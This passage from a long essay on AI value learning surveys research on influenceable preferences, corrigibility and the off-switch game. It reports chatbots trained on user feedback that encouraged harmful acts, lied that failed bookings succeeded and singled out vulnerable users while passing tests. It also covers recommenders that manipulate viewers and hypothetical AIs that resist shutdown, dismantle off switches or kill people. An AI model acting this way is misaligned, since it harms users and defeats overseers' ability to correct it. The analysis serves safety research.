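However, Hibbard doesn't think an AI should serve the same values for ever. As people become richer and better educated, their values will change, and he would consider it a catastrophe if AI went on serving the old ones. He compares this to running today's world according to the prejudices of past centuries. The agent must therefore relearn people's values from time to time, whether or not doing so scores well under its current utility function.

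This creates a conflict between the agent's current utility function and its future one. Suppose Ida now cares most about her garden, and the agent predicts that in ten years she will care more about travel. After the update, it will spend her money on trips, which its current utility function rates poorly. It can score better on its current function by disabling the update or by preventing Ida from developing a taste for travel.

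Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. Armstrong had called one case of it "motivated value selection". Hibbard prefers his own term because it covers more cases, such as an agent that maximises utility under a constraint and so has a reason to remove the constraint. He proposes avoiding the inconsistency with agents that model themselves. But even a successful update would not settle which changes in Ida the agent should accept, especially if the agent helped to cause them.

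### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has a set of world states s, a set of actions a, and a set of cognitive states θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition rule

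T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a changes both the world and the person. The score for a whole history is a sum of rewards,

R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

and the designers have to decide which θ belongs in each term. If one policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, it is the natural one to aim for. Otherwise Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

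In the main example given by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He gives this a reward of −100 in his original state and +100 once converted. If each step is scored by the reward he gives at the time, converting him yields −100 at the first step and +100 at every later one, so the total is positive from the third step onwards. They prove a general version for a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot return from the second to the first. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

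Ida's case fits this result. Even if she scores the day of the operation 0, the sock plan totals 0 + 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98 over three days, while leaving her alone totals 1.8.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose judgement counts and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI can gain by making the person easier to please |
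| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier selves have no say, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in early wants or make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have become without the AI | It gives up on improving on that course and still allows some bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided they change exactly as they would have without the AI | It may leave the AI almost nothing to do |
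| Myopic reward | The person's at this step, ignoring the future | Quick forms of influence still pay, and the AI can't plan |
| Privileged reward | That of one version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | That of every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Several of these resemble existing practice. Recommenders trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard training of language models from human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. A flattering answer can therefore score well by improving the reader's opinion of it.

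An AI that serves only a person's initial wants can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate the life, scoring it −10 at each step. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

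Shortening the AI's planning horizon can remove its incentive to influence users slowly, such as by converting them to conspiracy theories. But it also strengthens the incentive to recommend clickbait, because users click at once and lose trust in the recommendations only later. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

ParetoUD is one of their own proposals. The AI may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This rules out the brain operation, but it also gives the sock-lover a veto over Ida's holiday if Ida would otherwise have spent part of the fare on socks. The sock-lover has this veto even if she never exists, as long as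 the AI could create her.

We can't always tell from the mathematics which influence is acceptable. Suppose the recommender offers piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and the man dislikes them at first but later loves them. The numbers could be the same, but many people would now approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, and they do so while assuming that the AI already knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. An AI that had to learn these from behaviour would also face all the difficulties of the earlier cases.

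### What ratings and clicks reward

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes recommenders' incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. It adds that personalised assistants have the opposite fault when they take a user's current preferences as their target, because they miss changes in the user and in society. The evidence that users' feedback rewards harmful influence is more limited and comes from different kinds of study.

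*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave to conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It looked for conversations with the potential to disempower users by distorting their view of reality, their value judgements or their actions. For all three kinds of distortion, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than the baseline. When the distortion had actually happened, users still rated conversations that had distorted their view of reality above the baseline, but they rated those that had distorted their value judgements or actions well below it.

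Somebody with a distorted view of reality may not know it, which could explain why those conversations kept their good ratings. A user who regrets acting on advice can at least complain about it. The study is also limited because users rated whole conversations, and there was no record of how the same users would have rated a different reply. Some of them may have arrived wanting agreement, in which case the chatbot satisfied an existing want rather than creating one.

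In a controlled test described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the chatbot held short conversations with other language models, which played the users and rated it. An algorithm designed for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data then updated the chatbot. The conversations began from about 128,000 prompts in four settings: therapy-like chat, booking assistance, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

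Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use in users who wanted approval for them, and the booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

The advice setting comes closest to changing a person. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. Those who did it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, because real users would often have a bad experience or change their minds later.

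In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent did, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. A tester who tried it on 50 random users would have a 36 per cent chance of meeting none of the vulnerable ones. But the simulation made these users fairly easy to recognise, because the researchers had asked another model to describe them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot found people who were easy to satisfy, which is less alarming than making people that way, but a developer who looked only at average ratings would find it hard to tell the two apart.

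Williams and colleagues found no reliable fix. Mixing safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using other models to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers expected more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective.

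A recommender can do harm without changing anyone's tastes. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated 150 users of a system that picks one video a day for each of them from 1,000. Five numbers describe what a user enjoys, and five more describe which tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on them. The chance that the user watches a video to the end is

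exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, compared with 0 for doing something else.

A system that had access to all ten numbers and picked videos to get them watched succeeded about 77 per cent of the time, but it left users with an average reward of about −2.4, so they would have been better off doing something else. A system that always picked the video the user would most enjoy succeeded only 46 per cent of the time and gave users an average reward of about +3.

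The simulated users' tastes and weaknesses never change, so the first system can't get much beyond 77 per cent. Under the formula, a user whose ten numbers exactly matched a video's would always watch it to the end, so a system that could shift users' numbers towards those of the videos in its library would have an incentive to do so. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) describes simulations in which AI systems could affect people's values. Those values sometimes changed drastically even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them.

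All of these simulations assume how people respond, so they show what an AI would learn to do if those assumptions were true. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* come from real users but can't show what caused them. Together, the simulations and ratings support the claim that feedback can reward harmful influence, but they don't show how often a deployed system has changed what its users want.

### The wants of a fifteen-year-old

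Recording what Ida wants today and serving that permanently would protect her from the socks and the rock, but the AI wouldn't adapt if she changed her mind. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people's preferences change in regular ways as they age. Adolescents care more about novelty and peer approval, and older people care more about close relationships. If the AI had recorded Ida's wants when she was fifteen, it would still be seeking novelty and peer approval for her at sixty, even if she had come to care more about close relationships.

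Even the wants of a single day can be hard to record. Kanwal and Tran note that people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor gives its survival rate instead of its death rate, though the probabilities are the same. Hunger makes people more impatient. People also often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. An AI that asked Ida to choose between the choir and the garden might therefore create a preference by asking, and then fix it for life.

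Carroll and colleagues give an example in which neither the earlier wish nor the later one clearly deserves priority. For the sake of her health, a woman asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. Refusing would overrule what she wants now, but agreeing would make her earlier request useless in the situation she made it for. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might go further and make her worry less about her health.

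Fixing the record of a person's wants also does the most harm when someone has already influenced those wants. If the man in the conspiracy example was converted before the AI recorded his wants, the AI will keep him a conspiracy theorist and convert him again if he drifts back to his original views. Updating the record regularly may not help, because as long as he remains one he will ask for more of the same.

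A more flexible remedy is to hold constant Ida's present wishes about how she changes, and let her other wants change in the ways those wishes allow. She might accept losing interest in singing through boredom or a good argument against it, but not through an operation. In the discussion under Armstrong's 2016 post, Christiano understood Stuart Russell to hold a similar view, that an AI should learn how people want to deliberate and then carry out that deliberation. Another participant, Wei Dai, worried that people don't understand how they work out their values, or how they would recognise a right answer. He expected AI to help with this much later than with better-understood work such as mathematics, and he thought many people might be wrong about how to do it.

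Carroll and colleagues' model can't express such wishes directly because its reward functions don't evaluate changes from one reward function to another. They suggest adding such evaluations. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI should support changes that people endorse on reflection and that rest on good information, with limits on manipulation. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already try to change what people want, so a complete ban on influence would rule out much influence that society considers legitimate.

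Mitelut and colleagues would add a separate goal of preserving people's agency, meaning their ability to control their own future. They argue that an AI which only serves people's intentions will tend to reshape those intentions, even if it isn't seeking power. This goal would give the AI a reason not to turn Ida into someone who can only choose between socks. But the AI would have to predict how its actions affect her future control over her life, and Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that doing this for many people would take a lot of computation.

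### Sour grapes

The AI could raise Ida's score without touching her brain. It could stop mentioning her brother, hide the choir's posters, and keep her busy until she stopped thinking about the four wishes it can't fulfil. She would then want six things and have all six, so her score would rise from 0.6 to 1. A July 2026 version of Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* argues that if we measure only whether people get what they say they want, we can't distinguish this AI from one that respects them.

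The philosopher Jon Elster examined the human version of this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. They adjust to what is available through a process that the person neither chooses nor notices, unlike wants that people deliberately cultivate. He used the idea to criticise utilitarianism, because a society judged by how well it satisfies people's wants could do well by giving them so little that they stop wanting more.

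Elster's argument is also a problem for an AI that serves Ida's present wants, because those wants may have adapted before the AI arrived. Perhaps she would have wanted to go to university, but her family never allowed it and she stopped thinking about it, so it isn't among her ten wishes. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want in matters such as work, care and risk. If the AI keeps those wants fixed, it preserves the effects of the inequality. If it replaces them with the wants she would have had in a fairer world, it has to decide which world that is and what she would have wanted there. Those wants are the privileged reward from Carroll and colleagues' table, and serving them could lead the AI to overrule her in almost everything.

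But some adaptation is good for people. If Ida accepts that she will never sing and becomes absorbed in her garden, she may be better off than if she had kept hoping. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are perfectly rational, and that people can tell the good ones from the bad by appraising their own preferences. This seems reasonable when nobody has tampered with the appraisal. An AI that can make Ida love socks could also make her glad that she does, so it would have to ask her before the change, and she would then be judging a life of gardening she hadn't tried.

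## Paperclips in our favourite colour: whether uncertainty and deference repair a wrong model

The usual reply to cases like Ida's is that an AI unsure of what people want will ask before it acts and let them correct it. Suppose an old pear tree shades Vera's kitchen, and her gardening robot is considering felling it. The robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that she would be glad of the light, in which case felling the tree is worth 10 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that she loves the tree, in which case felling it is worth −10.

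The robot can fell the tree at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for Vera to let it go ahead or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse this choice in *The Off-Switch Game*. Felling the tree at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If Vera knows what she wants, she will stop the robot only if she loves the tree, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even though it thinks felling the tree is probably right.

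Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse when the human is rational, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad for her. The robot gains from waiting because it learns something about the tree from Vera's decision. If lightning cut the power four times in ten, regardless of what she wanted, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to fell the tree at once.

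### When asking stops being worthwhile

Let p be the robot's probability that Vera wants the tree gone. When p is above one half, felling the tree at once is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10p, so the robot gains 10(1 − p) by waiting. This gain is 4 when p is 60 per cent, 0.1 when p is 99 per cent, and zero when the robot is certain.

Asking usually has a downside. If interrupting Vera reduces utility by 0.5, the robot stops asking when p passes 95 per cent, and once it is certain, any reduction is enough to stop it. Only the robot's belief enters this calculation, so a mistaken belief has the same effect as a correct one. A robot that is wrongly certain that felling a tree will please Vera will fell it without asking, even if she loves the tree.

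The robot may also allow for mistakes by Vera. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right, waiting is worth 10(p − e). This beats felling the tree at once only if

1 − p > e

so the robot asks only while it doubts itself more than it doubts her. If she is wrong one time in ten, it stops asking at 90 per cent. This can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the robot has to estimate both sides of the inequality, and it could be overconfident about the tree and too dismissive of Vera.

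They also work out the case where the robot's belief about the value of its plan follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the plan rises with the plan's value to her, averaged over the robot's belief about that value. C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The more uncertain the robot is about the plan's value, the more attractive it is to wait for her decision, provided that her decisions depend on that value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

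Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot that learned nothing from Vera's past requests would be easy to stop, but it would have no basis for choosing which jobs to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty also reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

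The robot's willingness to switch off also depends on the game ending after one decision. The forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 to the human and the other 1. The robot proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that this action is bad, but the other might be good and 99 rounds remain, so its best policy is to stay on and propose the other. The post fixes this by giving the human a third answer, "wait". A robot that hears "shut down" when the human could have said "wait" can conclude that it has nothing useful left to propose.

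The post also points out that people find long plans harder to judge than single actions. They could approve one small step at a time, but a household robot that asked before it picked up each mug would be almost useless, so the best policy probably includes some actions that nobody has approved. The post suggests treating corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, as a matter of degree. A robot that asks only when it has real doubts might be safe enough and far more useful, if its doubts are well calibrated.

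### The option of finding out first

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and others developed this worry into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference.

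The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). An AI considers three theories of what people want equally likely: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI takes this as strong evidence against blue paperclips, which leaves the other two about equally likely.

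Let the best possible outcome under the correct theory be worth 1, and let q be what people would achieve, by the same measure, if they switched the AI off and carried on without it:

| What the AI does next | Expected value by its own measure |
|---|---|
| Makes only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 0.5 |
| Makes half of each | 0.5 |
| Lets the programmer switch it off | q |
| Stays on, finds out which theory is right, then acts | Close to 1 |

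The option in the last row is better than switching off however many theories there are, unless finding out which theory is right is very difficult or people would do nearly as well without the AI. An AI that expects to learn the answer later therefore has a reason to resist being switched off now. Without the last row, more uncertainty would seem to make the AI safer. The AI should then let itself be switched off whenever q is above 0.5, and with a million equally likely theories, q would only have to be above one in a million.

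This might not matter if the AI ended up with the right answer. Alexander's main illustration is an AI that has adopted only one small part of what people care about. It intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and its best guess is blue. People try to switch it off, and it resists. They point out that it can't be sure of the colour, and that if they were left in charge, they would probably fill the universe with good things in colours they like. The AI asks for their favourite colour. They say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

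The AI was uncertain, asked a sensible question and believed the answer. But all its theories were about colour, so it couldn't learn from the answer that people don't want a universe of paperclips. Alexander admits the example is deliberately outrageous, but he thinks the same reasoning applies to an AI whose final idea of human preferences is only 1 per cent wrong, because it would still rather act on that idea than be switched off.

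### Keeping the hypotheses broad

Stuart Russell, who leads CHAI, the institute behind much of the work on assistance games, replied to Alexander's post. He objected that the paperclip AI is completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to every utility function that wasn't about paperclips. He proposed starting from a weak prior, which spreads probability over a wide range of utility functions, and letting evidence narrow it gradually. While it was still uncertain, the AI would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more.

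Even a small amount of doubt can make a large difference. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.01 to people wanting something other than paperclips. It thinks that people would protest with probability 0.9 if that were true, and with probability 0.001 if they did want paperclips. After a protest, the probability that they want something else becomes

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.90

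If the AI had started at 0 instead of 0.01, it would have stayed at 0 however loudly people protested.

The result also depends on how the AI interprets protests. If it thought people protest half the time against things they want, the same protest would raise the probability from 1 per cent to only about 1.8 per cent. A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you beg it for chocolate, it may decide you are biased against admitting to such a plain taste.

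But the hypotheses about how people behave can't be too broad. Suppose Vera's robot thinks it equally likely that she uses the off switch in her own interest and that she always uses it against her own interest. In the first case, waiting is worth 6. In the second, it is worth −4, because she would save the tree when she wanted it gone and let the robot fell it when she loved it. The average is 1, less than the 2 from felling the tree at once, so the robot doesn't ask. It asks only if it is more than 60 per cent confident that she uses the switch in her own interest. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that her behaviour alone can't give it that confidence.

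Considering many things a person might want therefore helps an AI only if it also has a fairly narrow view of what a protest means. That view is another normative assumption, like the ones Alice's friends make about her at the poker table. Commenters on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* suggest using several models of human behaviour, or methods of inference that don't rely on a precise one. One of them thinks that no model of people will ever be free of error unless it fully simulates their minds.

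Yudkowsky replied to Russell that the AI can stop asking before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking for it, and then acts on the average of the remaining utility functions. If it foresees this point, it will protect itself now. He believes that for any learning rule anyone can currently write down, this average would be far from what people value, and that maximising it would destroy everything they care about.

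Russell also argued that staying on to observe people is an action. If the AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it can't be sure that people would allow it to stay on, so by the logic of the off-switch game it should ask. He saw no problem with observation that is guaranteed to be harmless. But the AI would judge harm by its own hypotheses. The paperclip AI is sure that staying on leads to more paperclips of the right colour, so it has nothing to gain by asking permission.

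Russell also replied that small errors needn't matter. If the AI maximises a slightly wrong utility function and people still get 99.9 per cent of what the right one would have given them, they are probably far better off than without the AI's help. Russell is measuring the error by its results here. An error that looks small in the utility function itself can do much more harm, as when a slight confusion of means with ends left Nina in a queue forever.

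Alexander, like one reader of Shah's post on ambitious value learning, had complained that inferring preferences only replaces the problem of specifying them with the problem of specifying the rules of inference. Russell compared this to being asked for the square root of a number with a trillion digits, where writing down a method and proving that it works is real progress even if nobody has calculated the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that an AI with an imperfect rule wouldn't let people switch it off, and that they would never need to switch off an AI with a perfect one.

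Alexander declined to choose a winner. He thought the dispute depended on whether an AI could end up with a model of people's preferences that nothing they did could correct. I don't think the off-switch game can settle this, because it assumes the robot starts with the right probabilities.

### Robots that start from the wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when that assumption fails. In its simulations, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, and the human's reward is a weighted sum of them. The robot doesn't know the weights, so it estimates them from the orders, which sometimes contain random mistakes. It then either obeys or takes the action it estimates the human would prefer.

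With the right model, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the human makes mistakes. As it learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are actually best. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it takes longer to learn.

The results changed when the researchers gave the robot the wrong list of features. With some irrelevant features added to the right ones, the robot was more obedient than it should have been, but it eventually did as well as possible. When features were missing, it wasn't obedient enough and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

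A robot can disobey because its model of a person's reward is missing a feature. Vera, for example, asks her robot to cut her hedge to 1.5 metres because she wants privacy without losing too much light. The robot can cut it to 1, 1.5 or 2 metres, but it assumes that her reward is proportional to height, with a weight that may be positive or negative. A positive weight makes 2 metres best and a negative one makes 1 metre best, but no weight makes 1.5 metres her favourite. At most, the robot could conclude that she doesn't care about the height, and then it would have no reason to pick the one she asked for.

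The robot's estimate of how often people make mistakes can matter less. As with Ruth's coffee, a wrong estimate may change only the scale of the inferred reward, so the robot still ranks every action the same way. Milli and colleagues prove this for a robot that chooses the weights under which a person's orders are most probable, when the person makes Boltzmann-style errors. A fully Bayesian robot is more sensitive to the estimate, because if it believes Vera is erratic, it relies less on her orders and more on its prior.

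Even when the robot ranks Vera's preferences correctly, it may badly misjudge how much something matters to her. Suppose she stops it from cutting her roses on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day doesn't hear it coming. If the robot mistakes this lapse for a Boltzmann error with β = 1, it infers that the roses are worth log 99 ≈ 4.6 to her. If she had missed it only once in 1,000 days, the estimate would be log 999 ≈ 6.9. Reducing her inattention by less than one percentage point raises the estimate by half, which could determine whether the robot sacrifices the roses to save the hedge.

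Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it checks whether it would have chosen the same action after seeing only that order. A robot with the right features nearly always would. If too many of the ten orders fail the check, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when they weren't. The test relies on knowing how this particular estimation method should respond to a single order, and the researchers knew of no equally simple test for the fully Bayesian robot.

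Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an error that the robot can't detect. The robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 to the human and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, in which case the robot thinks the risky plan is worth 2 + 52θ, or either 2 or 54.

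A robot with this fault prefers the risky plan whatever it learns about θ, so the human's orders don't change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot has the fault and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if she got the maximum of 2 in every other case, the total would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so she would be better off without the robot. An off switch doesn't help if the robot is free to ignore it, because a faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from switching off.

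Carey compares several repairs:

| Repair | What happens | Best average for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order | She can stop the faulty robot | 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can go round the place where the switch works | The faulty robot goes round it | Below 0 |
| Also give it a large reward for shutting down | The robot shuts down even when it has no fault | 0 |
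| Instead, make shutting down worth as much to it as carrying on from there | It depends on whether avoiding the switch has a small cost or a small benefit | 0.9 or below 0 |

In the last row, a robot that could find another use for the switch's parts would have a reason to dismantle the switch. Carey concludes that shutdown shouldn't depend on the robot's whole model of human preferences being right. He would rather it depended on one small piece of code that designers can check, though his table shows that hard-coding alone isn't enough if the robot can avoid the switch.

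*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a class of problems in which an agent can tamper with its own rewards or shut down. It proves that no single reward function can make an agent satisfy all five standard conditions for corrigibility across the whole class. It instead proposes several rewards in a strict order, so the agent considers its task only after it has met the conditions on shutdown, tampering and catastrophic actions. The designers would still have to define those conditions correctly, but that might be easier than defining everything people want.

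A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* defended the original work against Carey's criticism, arguing that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. As far as the commenter knew, Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues had never claimed that the assistance game would make an AI corrigible under Carey's assumptions. Another researcher, who had written about the advantages of assistance games, said that the best policies would tend to avoid shutdown both in those games and in ordinary reward learning.

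### An assistant that learns which house to build

Alexander also objected in his 2022 post that training modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour left no natural place for uncertainty about a person's goals. Most of the assistance games researchers had solved by then had about ten possible goals or fewer.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to play a much larger assistance game. A person and an AI assistant build a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the blueprint. Both receive a reward of 1 whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose 1 whenever either makes a mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

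With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building. AssistanceZero separates predicting from choosing moves. Its network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

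The researchers tested the assistant with 16 people, who each built one house several times under different conditions. The assistant significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or remove themselves. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an experienced human assistant and 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate one. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

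Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour, and the choice of model made a large difference. Two models assumed that people choose nearly optimally, and one of these was roughly Boltzmann-rational. The simulated people in these two models finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Assistants trained with these models performed worst. The model the researchers chose combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 building sessions. Its simulated people finished 26 per cent in that time.

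This answers part of Alexander's practical objection, because it shows that a trained neural network can act helpfully while still unsure of a person's goal. It is also good evidence that a more realistic human model makes a better assistant. But the experiment didn't test the situation that worried Yudkowsky. The assistant had never seen the test houses, but it knew the goal was always an arrangement of ten familiar types of block. A paperclip AI could likewise consider 10⁴⁰⁰ shades of red and still wrongly assume that we want paperclips.

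The researchers also assigned each participant a house to build, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted, and the reward didn't account for anyone who enjoyed building and would rather do it alone. Yudkowsky had already accepted that AI systems can learn to pursue clearly defined goals in worlds that their programmers fully understand, and the experiment used such a world. The reported tests didn't include an off switch or a person whose goal wasn't among the assistant's hypotheses.

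Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would read the description of the task and judge whether the chatbot had completed it. This would encourage the chatbot to ask questions when a request was unclear, and discourage it from fooling the user, because the judge would mark it down even if the user was fooled. But the judge would have no information about the user beyond the description. If the description of Vera's task included "more light in the kitchen" but not that she loved the pear tree, a chatbot that advised her to fell the tree could get full marks.
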